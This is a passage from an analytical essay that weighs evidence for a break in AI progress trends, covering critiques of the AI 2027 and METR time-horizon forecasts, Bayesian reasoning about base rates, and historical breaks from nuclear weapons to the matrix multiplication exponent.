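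Thorstad also objects to inferring lasting growth from a short period. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made a huge difference in what they could design, since Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing much. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. A famous 1960 model shows the danger of extrapolating growth. The model fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Birth rates fell, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion.

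The estimates of r are evidence, but they have the same weakness. Economists have tested models like Jones's mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster. The models also imply that infinite labour would bring infinite progress instantly, which can't be right, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation.

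This is more serious for larger breaks. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings take 17 months instead of the 40 they would take at today's pace, so software ends up about two years ahead of trend. A ten-year lead would require about 31 doublings, a two-billionfold improvement. The equation predicts that these would be complete before the end of the nineteenth month, but only if λ and β stay the same throughout.

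People who extrapolate face some of the same difficulty, because their forecasts also depend on ideas not running out. Software that goes on doubling every 4.5 months for ten years would double about 27 times, a hundred-millionfold improvement. But extrapolating doesn't require knowing what happens when research labour grows from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions, a change for which there is no past data.

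### Combining the evidence with the base rate

Evidence about AI's feedback loop can be used to adjust the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the method:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a break is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

The 9.6% chance of a break within ten years corresponds to odds of 0.096 ÷ 0.904, or about 0.106. If the evidence is five times as likely when a break is coming as when one isn't, the odds rise to 0.53 and the probability to about 35%. For example, if 96 of 1,000 trends will break, forecasters might find a strong feedback loop in half of those 96 and in a tenth of the other 904. That would be 48 strong loops in trends that will break and about 90 in trends that won't, so about 35% of the trends with strong loops (48 of 138) would break.

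Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence fits this framework, since it applies to claims with a low prior probability. Someone who starts with a prior of 1% instead of 9.6% reaches only about 5% with the same evidence.

The factor of five is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. To estimate it independently, a forecaster needs to estimate both chances from something other than expectations about AI, and history is one possible source. Researchers could take a sample of past technologies, use data from before any break to estimate how strong each feedback loop was, and then count how many technologies broke from their trends. The semiconductor case suggests that a high ratio of λ to β would be weak evidence by itself, because chips had one and stayed on their trend. Researchers would also need to record how much of the work of improving each technology was done by the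 technology itself.

Experiments on AI could also help, and Ho and Whitfill think they are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or a more capable AI model, and measuring the difference in their progress. Before the experiment, forecasters should say how likely each result would be with and without a coming break. They also have to accept a result that makes a break less likely. On the figures above, failing to find a strong loop would lower the probability of a break from 9.6% to about 5.6%.

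Counting the same evidence more than once would exaggerate the result. Anthropic's code figures, its engineers' reports of higher productivity and OpenAI's spending on AI coding largely reflect the same development, the arrival of capable coding systems. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by five, would raise the probability from 9.6% to 93%.

The estimate is circular if the forecaster's choice of factor depends on already expecting the break. A forecaster might see AI research being automated rapidly and decide that this would be very unlikely if progress were going to stay on trend. If their only reason is a belief that automation must lead to an explosion, they have assumed the conclusion in choosing the factor of five. The arithmetic would still give 35%, but someone who doubts the break would have no reason to accept that estimate.

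## Forecasting models whose curve already contains the break

A forecaster can hide an assumption in any of a forecasting model's many numbers. But a published model's assumptions are written down as equations and code, so critics can change them one at a time and see how the forecast changes. They have done this most thoroughly with the timelines model that Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built for AI 2027, which is based on METR's time horizons.

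### What a time horizon measures

METR gives AI systems more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For each AI system, it then fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. If t is the time a person needs, h is the system's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

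chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports a shorter 80% horizon, which the AI 2027 model uses. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI system works on it, which is usually several times less. A two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the project might finish sooner. A model's success rate also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

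On data up to March 2025, METR's exponential curve fitted the time horizons of successive models much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

### Doublings that shrink by a tenth

Lifland and Jurkovic tried to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI system that could replace a company's programmers while working 30 times as fast and as cheaply. Jurkovic guessed that this would require an 80% horizon of a month and a half of work, and Lifland guessed ten years. Their simulation started from a horizon of 15 minutes in spring 2025 and ran many times, varying most of the other numbers. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth in the horizon, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slower growth.

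In the superexponential runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which was the central estimate, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon passes every length, including a trillion years, by about the end of 2028. The limit is the first doubling time divided by 0.1 and does not depend on the starting horizon.

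In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the physicist and blogger titotal worked this out from the forecasters' verbal description, since they had given almost no equations. A Reddit user had already tried an extreme case, replacing the 15 minutes in the simulation with 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2035, and the most likely date was mid-2026. The median was probably so much later than the most likely date because many runs used an ordinary exponential, which takes far longer from such a low start.

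The table shows the difference, in months from the start. It assumes the central doubling time and a 167-hour working month, and excludes any speed-up from AI helping with research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 working months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 working months | 206 | 44.6 |
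| 15 nanoseconds | 10 working years | 234 | 44.8 |

Making the first AI system 60 billion times worse delays the exponential forecast by more than 13 years, but the other forecast by at most 15 months.

The nanosecond test is a little unfair because it lowers the starting horizon but leaves the first doubling at 4.5 months. If doublings get shorter as tasks get longer, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 doublings further back on the same curve, and its next doubling should take about 16 years. The curve would then need more than 160 years to reach infinity, a much less absurd result.

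The test does show that the date comes almost entirely from two numbers, the 4.5 months and the 10%. The 4.5 months had some support in METR's data, but the 10% had very little support. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland recalled the reasoning as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable". The original simulation also used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, although few other numbers affected the result as much.

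titotal didn't think that reaching infinity made the curve invalid. A formula can be a good approximation for a few years and absurd afterwards, and the forecasters stopped using this one once the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. But titotal wanted strong evidence for such an unusual curve.

### The argument for an infinite horizon

Lifland's main argument is that AI systems will eventually be better than the best people at essentially every task, however long. Their chance of success would then stay above one half at every task length, making the horizon infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially.

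This reasoning is not circular, because someone who doubts that anything dramatic will happen by 2027 can still believe that AI will outdo people someday, perhaps in 2100. It is less clear whether the conclusion follows.

An AI system can be better than people at a task and still fail at it more than half the time. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, pointed out that METR's task times come only from people who succeeded. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain task in an hour, and an AI system manages it 30% of the time. The system is far better than people at this task, yet its failures count as evidence for a horizon of less than an hour. The original AI 2027 write-up had conceded much the same point, and said it was unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite. Lifland prefers a definition that assumes the person will always finish eventually and requires the AI system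 to be at least as efficient. An infinite horizon is more plausible under that definition, but the past data were measured using METR's.

titotal objected that an infinite horizon makes no sense, because it would mean doing tasks that take a person forever. This objection seems weaker. Take a system that succeeds on 80% of 25-minute tasks, and suppose that only β changes. With β at 0.8, its 50% horizon is 2.4 hours. Halving β gives 13 hours, halving it again gives 427 hours, and halving it once more gives more than 200 working years. At zero, the system does equally well on tasks of every length and the horizon is infinite, although it still fails a fifth of the time.

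*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about engineering, where the average time between failures becomes infinite when a machine reaches 100% reliability. The infinity comes from the choice of scale, so nothing physically impossible has happened. But this also makes an infinite horizon less impressive. A system could have an infinite horizon on METR's kind of task and still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

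Lifland expects β to fall as AI systems get better at long tasks, but said in the interview that this didn't seem to be happening yet. A falling β would widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. But participants in the online discussion *METR Time Horizons* noticed the two separating in the newest models, after years of moving together. One of them passed on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

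The argument also doesn't establish when the break will come. Horizons could grow exponentially until 2050 and only then start growing faster than exponentially. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well, predict infinite horizons in 2045, and have a forecast that was "just as legit". Lifland answered that forecasts would have to depend on intuition until forecasters found a trend with more agreement about how to extend it. So the argument is an independent reason to expect a regime change in this measure eventually, but not to expect it in the 2020s.

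### Whether longer tasks get easier

Lifland based the timing on a different claim, that each doubling requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can carry out a 100-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and needs few new skills to carry out a 500-year one. The AI 2027 write-up suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each gap contains roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so this guess agrees with the 10% rule.

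titotal doubted it. An amateur can often do a week's programming by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience. AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

Researchers can test this claim, at least for short tasks. METR's basic method assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops that assumption and estimates the relation from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises roughly in line with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

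In this range, then, later doublings have been harder, the opposite of what the 10% rule requires. This can't refute a claim about tasks that take months or years, but it does show that a bend in the horizon chart can come from the tasks. A system that improved at a constant pace would move quickly through the easier doublings and then appear to slow down.

### Checks that expose a built-in conclusion

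Changing the starting value is one way to test whether a conclusion is built into a model. If a forecast barely changes when AI systems are assumed to start out billions of times worse, it depends little on their measured ability.

titotal fitted two curves to the 11 points in METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. In one, each doubling took about 8.4% less time than the last. The other also accelerated, but more gently. The two curves were almost identical over the past data, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal drew six curves in all, some of which fitted only if certain points were ignored. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. METR's own exponential gave 2031 on Jurkovic's threshold and 2035 on Lifland's.

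A second version of the AI 2027 model, which its creators preferred, began with the date when AI systems would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The forecasters put that score at 1.5 and fitted an S-curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference, but all of those are above 1.5, so the curve was bound to cross it. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. AI systems may well be able to beat the best human score, but this test could not have shown that they can't. The S-curve mattered little anyway, because the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement.

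A model can also be run backwards. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in every run that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even their "exponential" runs were superexponential. titotal extended the formula into the past and found that it implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%. The forecasters could have found this mistake without waiting for new data.

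The most convincing check is to hold back recent data and see which curve predicts it, but similar curves take time to separate. Starting from 15 minutes, a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months gives a horizon of 60 minutes after nine months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon is 65 minutes. The two forecasts are 10 hours and 38 hours after two years, and 64 hours and nearly five working years after three. A few months of new results can therefore show that the doubling time is wrong, but can hardly show whether it is shrinking.

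### What the later models changed

In December 2025 Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo (AI 2027's lead author) and their colleagues replaced the model with a more elaborate one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the new model the horizon grows with effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rather than simply with time, so a slowdown in investment would slow it too. A range replaced the fixed 10%. To choose it, Lifland first wrote down how much harder some jumps in task length seemed than others, without looking at what the answers implied for the curve, and then gave a little weight to fitting past data. The range is still a judgement, but choosing it this way makes it harder to steer towards a preferred date.

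With central estimates and superexponential growth, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. Three other changes each added about a year: slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of other numbers. The forecast moved later even though Lifland raised the weight on superexponential growth, the most criticised assumption, from 45% to 90%. This suggests that shrinking doubling times were only part of the reason the original date was so early.

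They still matter a good deal. When Kokotajlo replaced them with a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the forecast date for the full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. A plain exponential with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gave 2030. The choice of years used to measure the trend mattered almost as much as the shape of the curve.

Some people had taken the faster growth since 2024 as a sign that the curve was superexponential. Kokotajlo was inclined to doubt this. Scores on other tests had also begun rising faster, including scores that nobody expects to go to infinity. Companies had also begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, and could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

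In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a model that avoids the dispute. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable numbers, and the one that decides whether doublings get easier can by itself move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight and doesn't use time horizons. It starts from f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so

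increase in research labour = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The share of tasks AI does rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. No quantity in the model becomes infinite, and software efficiency grows slower than exponentially. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

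So a forecaster can expect very fast progress in the early 2030s without using the 10% rule. But Kwa's model also assumes its endpoint. The automated share follows an S-curve that ends at 100%, so it is certain to pass 99% if effective compute keeps growing for long enough. When that happens depends on the model's other numbers, which Kwa calls educated guesses. The range for how quickly better AI leads to more automation implies that going from 50% to 99% could take anywhere from a 1,000-fold to a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the growth rate assumed for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, that would take between three and eight years. Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

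### A curve that has to level off

Ge and colleagues built in the opposite ending. Besides the single S-curve they fitted to METR's data, they tried a model with two:

horizon = basic ability × (1 + boost from reasoning)

Basic ability and the boost from training models to reason each follow an S-curve. In the fit, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024, and the boost was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

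They also prove, more generally, that the product of several S-curves whose steepest points are spread evenly over time keeps growing until the last of them bends, and then flattens. A breakthrough as large as reasoning would add another S-curve and postpone the plateau. No one can tell from the horizons measured so far whether one is coming. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a plateau without significant breakthroughs is "baked into" their model, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely those breakthroughs are.

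The number of S-curves therefore plays the same role here as the 10% did in AI 2027. They have independent reasons for their choice, since new technologies often improve fastest soon after their introduction, and making the basic models bigger had become extremely expensive. But as they acknowledge, breakthroughs have been common in AI over the past decade, and a model that doesn't allow for another one will inevitably forecast a plateau. METR objects that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, small changes in the data can enormously change the estimated ceiling.

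### Faster than exponential without infinity

A curve can be superexponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Critics of the AI 2027 curve concentrated on the fact that it does reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, the measure outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date.

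We can similarly change the AI 2027 rule so that successive doublings take 45/10, 45/11, 45/12 months and so on, which is 4.5, 4.1 and 3.75 months. These times are almost the same as under the 10% rule, but their sum grows without limit as doublings are added, so the horizon never becomes infinite. Ten doublings, enough to reach Jurkovic's threshold, take 32 months instead of 29. Reaching Lifland's higher threshold takes 45 months instead of 37.

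The curve reaches infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their lengths also shrink towards zero, but the total time grows without limit.

A minimum time for each doubling, such as the time it takes to train a model, would remove the infinity from the AI 2027 curve but leave most of the break. Suppose each doubling requires a new model, and a new model takes at least a month. The 10% rule still holds for the first 15 doublings, which take the horizon from 15 minutes to about four working years. After that, the horizon doubles every month. For forecasts of the next few years, it therefore matters less whether the curve reaches infinity than whether the first ten or fifteen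 doublings get shorter.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that a time horizon measures duration, not speed, so a longer horizon does not by itself make the next round of improvement faster. The feedback loop from AI research therefore can't justify the 10% rule. Lifland and Jurkovic had not claimed that it could, since they modelled the loop separately.

### The forecasts against newer data

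The first test people applied to the AI 2027 curve was misleading because, as Lifland had told titotal, the line they used did not come from the model. After tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter compared it with the superexponential line on a chart from the AI 2027 website, which stood at four hours at the end of 2025, and called the gap strong evidence against the model. If the simulation starts in April 2025, the 10% rule and a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months both give about 28 minutes for August, close to the actual result, so GPT-5 didn't favour either. Later in 2025 the 80% horizon fell behind Lifland's central estimates, and this shortfall accounted for about seven months of the delay in the December forecast.

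The 50% horizon then rose faster than the older trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported guessing in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, when the long-run trend implied slightly under 20. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval for the successor's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings.

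The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kokotajlo had feared this in December. Without reliable measurements of long horizons, nobody can tell whether the trend will stay exponential or is about to rise much faster.

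METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. AI systems did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

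Continued exponential growth counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks a computer can check. It is also mild evidence against the original 10% rule. That rule would have cut the doubling time to about two and a half months by November 2026, but Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart and describes the new chart as still exponential. Continued exponential growth doesn't rule out a curve that starts to bend later, which Lifland now thinks is likely.

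Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from the same month, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The AI 2027 scenario had a speed-up of 1.5 times in early 2026, so on this point events may not be far behind the scenario. The finding is evidence for the feedback loop, but not for doublings that get shorter.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the shortage of long tasks by combining many tests. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in software efficiency, so if growth were superexponential, the yearly gain would increase. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous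 record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it days later, so the jump is less likely to be a fluke of one model.

Five points are about four months of progress at 14 points a year, even before subtracting the time since the previous record. A jump equal to ten years of progress would be 140 points. The two high scores could be the start of faster growth or ordinary scatter around the line, and the next year of scores will be better evidence than any curve fitted to these. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

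## Breaks in single technologies and who foresaw them

Counts of past breaks leave out what people knew before each one. Histories of individual technologies can show how large a break was, who predicted it and why, and whether someone who doubted the prediction could have accepted those reasons. Histories of predicted breaks that never came are also needed, because a list of breaks can't include them.

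### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, soon after newspapers reported Ernest Rutherford's opinion that anyone who expected power from atoms was talking moonshine. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter an atom's nucleus easily. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a few neutrons could start a reaction that kept growing and gave off enormous energy. He patented the idea without knowing of such an element, and the ones he investigated over the next few years didn't work.

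A doubter in 1933 could therefore accept Szilard's reasoning and still expect no bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied the missing fact in December 1938, when they found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei were splitting, a process now called fission. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission released more than one new neutron on average.

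Whether a reaction keeps going depends on k, the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's uranium example. It equals ν × p, where ν is the average number of neutrons a fission releases and p is the chance that each one splits another nucleus. One fission leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

This comes to 2 fissions when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At k = 1 the total has no limit, and above 1 each generation is larger than the last. If the reaction doubles with each generation, about 81 generations are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and they take roughly a millionth of a second.

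In ordinary uranium, p is too low for a bomb. Only 0.7% of the metal is uranium-235, which splits readily. The rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Niels Bohr and others thought it impractical to separate the two in quantity. Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that earlier arguments had "seemed to exclude" a bomb. They proposed an option they said people had overlooked, which was to use nearly pure uranium-235.

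How much uranium-235 a bomb would need depends on how many neutrons escape. Neutrons are released throughout the metal but escape through its surface, and doubling the width of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. A larger sphere therefore loses a smaller share of them. Uranium-235 releases about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so the reaction sustains itself once about 40% of them cause another fission. The amount of metal at which this happens is the critical mass.

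Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at under a kilogram, but a bare sphere needs about 50. Their non-technical summary, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, put the energy of a bomb at about that of 1,000 tons of dynamite. The American Nuclear Society's history of the document, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, calls this estimate very conservative, and the Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen times as much energy. A British committee took up the proposal, though Frisch and Peierls, as refugees, could only advise it. Its 1941 report influenced the American programme. The committee expected to have material for a bomb by the end of 1943, which was more than a year too early.

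The forecast was wrong about the mass, energy and date, but right about the break. Its grounds also didn't depend on already believing in the bomb, since a sceptical physicist could measure the neutrons and the proportions of uranium, and could argue about the cost of separation. But few sceptics had the chance, because the memorandum was secret. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* says that a few years before the bombs were used, even physicists did not generally think them possible.

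According to Grace, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times. The earlier growth works out to one doubling every 500 years. At that pace, going from 2 to 4,500 would take about eleven doublings, or some 5,600 years, which is close to the 7,000 years given in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. If the earlier growth was linear instead, the same rounded figures would give three million years.

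Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates two changes. The first is a single pile of uranium suddenly going from almost inert to extremely reactive, which Yudkowsky compares with self-improving AI. The threshold at k = 1 fully explains this change. The second is the jump in explosive power between 1940 and 1945. That jump came mostly from a new source of energy rather than from the threshold, since nuclei store far more energy per kilogram than chemical bonds do.

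A threshold could still have contributed by making small, cheap bombs impossible, so that nobody built anything until they could afford a large one. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* finds that this doesn't fit the history well. The United States tried to build a bomb almost as soon as it looked feasible, rather than saving up for a known project, which suggests that a bomb was already worth paying for when scientists discovered it was possible.

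### Powered flight and crossing the Atlantic

Informed people disagreed about powered flight until it happened. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896 and thought a larger version could carry a person. The US War Department gave him $50,000 to build one. The aircraft crashed into the Potomac in October 1903 and again in December. After the first crash, a *New York Times* editorial guessed that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

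The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a better argument. If engineers double every dimension of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area but the machine weighs eight times as much, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. A model might therefore fly when a full-sized copy could not. This was a fair criticism of Langley, whose large machine was close to an enlarged copy of his model. But the argument assumes that the design, materials and speed stay the same. Lift grows with the square of speed, so flying 41% faster would carry the doubled load.

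Wilbur Wright was also pessimistic for a time. After disappointing glider trials in 1901, he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn the brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. The glider they built from their own measurements made hundreds of controlled flights in 1902. They then calculated the thrust they would need, added an engine and propellers, and flew on 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash.

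In 1903 the Wrights had much better grounds than Langley for expecting their machine to fly, and a doubter could have checked those grounds by repeating their measurements or watching their glider. Langley was right that people would soon fly, but his successful model didn't show that his large machine would hold together or that a pilot could control it.

The flight of 1903 is a less clear case of a break. It was the first value above zero for piloted powered flight, and AI Impacts leaves such values out. Nor was the Wright Flyer unusually fast, with a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. AI Impacts found only one break of more than ten years in aeroplane speeds between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year one in 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record.

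The large break came in 1919, on a different measure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ships had held the record until then because an aeroplane had to fly about 1,600 miles non-stop before it could compete. While engineers were extending the range of aeroplanes from a few hundred feet, they were also making them faster. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts the break in the speed of carrying a military load across at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace estimates that if the Wright Flyer had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

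Anyone plotting the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted a flight across the Atlantic. The *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for one in 1913, and several teams were ready to attempt it when the First World War ended.

Ballistic missiles passed a similar threshold in 1957, and here the physics fixes the size of the jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast the whole way. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile that covers a distance R from the most efficient launch angle has an average speed over the ground of

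√(gR ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this is about 7,000 knots. An airliner had set the record of 288 knots in 1945. A missile that could barely get across would therefore break the speed record by a huge margin, even if rockets had improved smoothly all along. The first one to have the range, the Soviet R-7, travelled at about 10,000 knots and was some 500 years ahead of the trend.

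Grace thinks people could have predicted this by comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes. Mechanics determined how fast a rocket had to go to reach its target, so only the date was in doubt. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile missile would be impossible for many years, and the R-7 flew less than twelve years later.

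These cases suggest that a threshold is a good reason to forecast a break when a new method must reach some minimum before it counts at all, and when it will be well above the existing record on the relevant measure by the time it does. Both conditions can be measured beforehand. If aeroplanes had gained range quickly but speed slowly, they would have crossed the same threshold without much of a break.

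### High-temperature superconductors

Nobody had such good grounds for expecting the superconductors discovered in 1986 and 1987. In the accepted theory, from 1957, some cold materials lose their electrical resistance because vibrations in the material bind electrons into pairs. Grace reports that physicists understood this theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The highest known temperature for superconductivity had been 23 kelvin since 1973, so the recent trend agreed with the theory.

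In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. They had been searching through such materials for about three years because Müller suspected that certain distortions in the crystal would promote superconductivity, so they were less surprised than everyone else. But few of their colleagues would have accepted his reasoning in advance, and physicists still disagree about why these ceramics superconduct.

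That discovery was only 26 years ahead of the trend, by AI Impacts' measure. The 140-year break came in 1987, from a related compound that worked above 90 kelvin. This larger break was easier to foresee, at least for a few weeks beforehand, because Paul Chu and his colleagues had squeezed the first ceramic and found that the temperature at which it began to superconduct rose past 50 kelvin. To get the same effect without the pressure, they then replaced the lanthanum with yttrium, whose atoms are smaller.

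The 30-kelvin limit followed from the theory only when physicists added assumptions about how strongly electrons and vibrations interact in real materials. In 2014 other physicists used the same general theory to predict that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at about 200 kelvin under extreme pressure, and experimenters measured 203 kelvin the following year. Someone who cited the theory in 1985 as proof that the record would stay below 30 kelvin was relying on the added assumptions, probably without noticing.

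### The matrix multiplication exponent

The most recent large break is in mathematics. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can achieve for very large matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, about 2.807.

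*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records since then. The exponent had fallen to 2.375477 by 1990 and then almost stopped falling. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) lowered it to 2.371339 by dropping a symmetry that earlier work had relied on. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered it to 2.371177.

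Then OpenAI published two AI-generated results within about two weeks. The first, in late September, showed that the exponent ω is below 2.258, and the second, in early October, showed that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of the second result. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent, so ω is exactly 9/4.

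The size of the break depends almost entirely on where the earlier trend starts. The table gives the gap between 9/4 and the August 2026 record in years of progress at the earlier rate.

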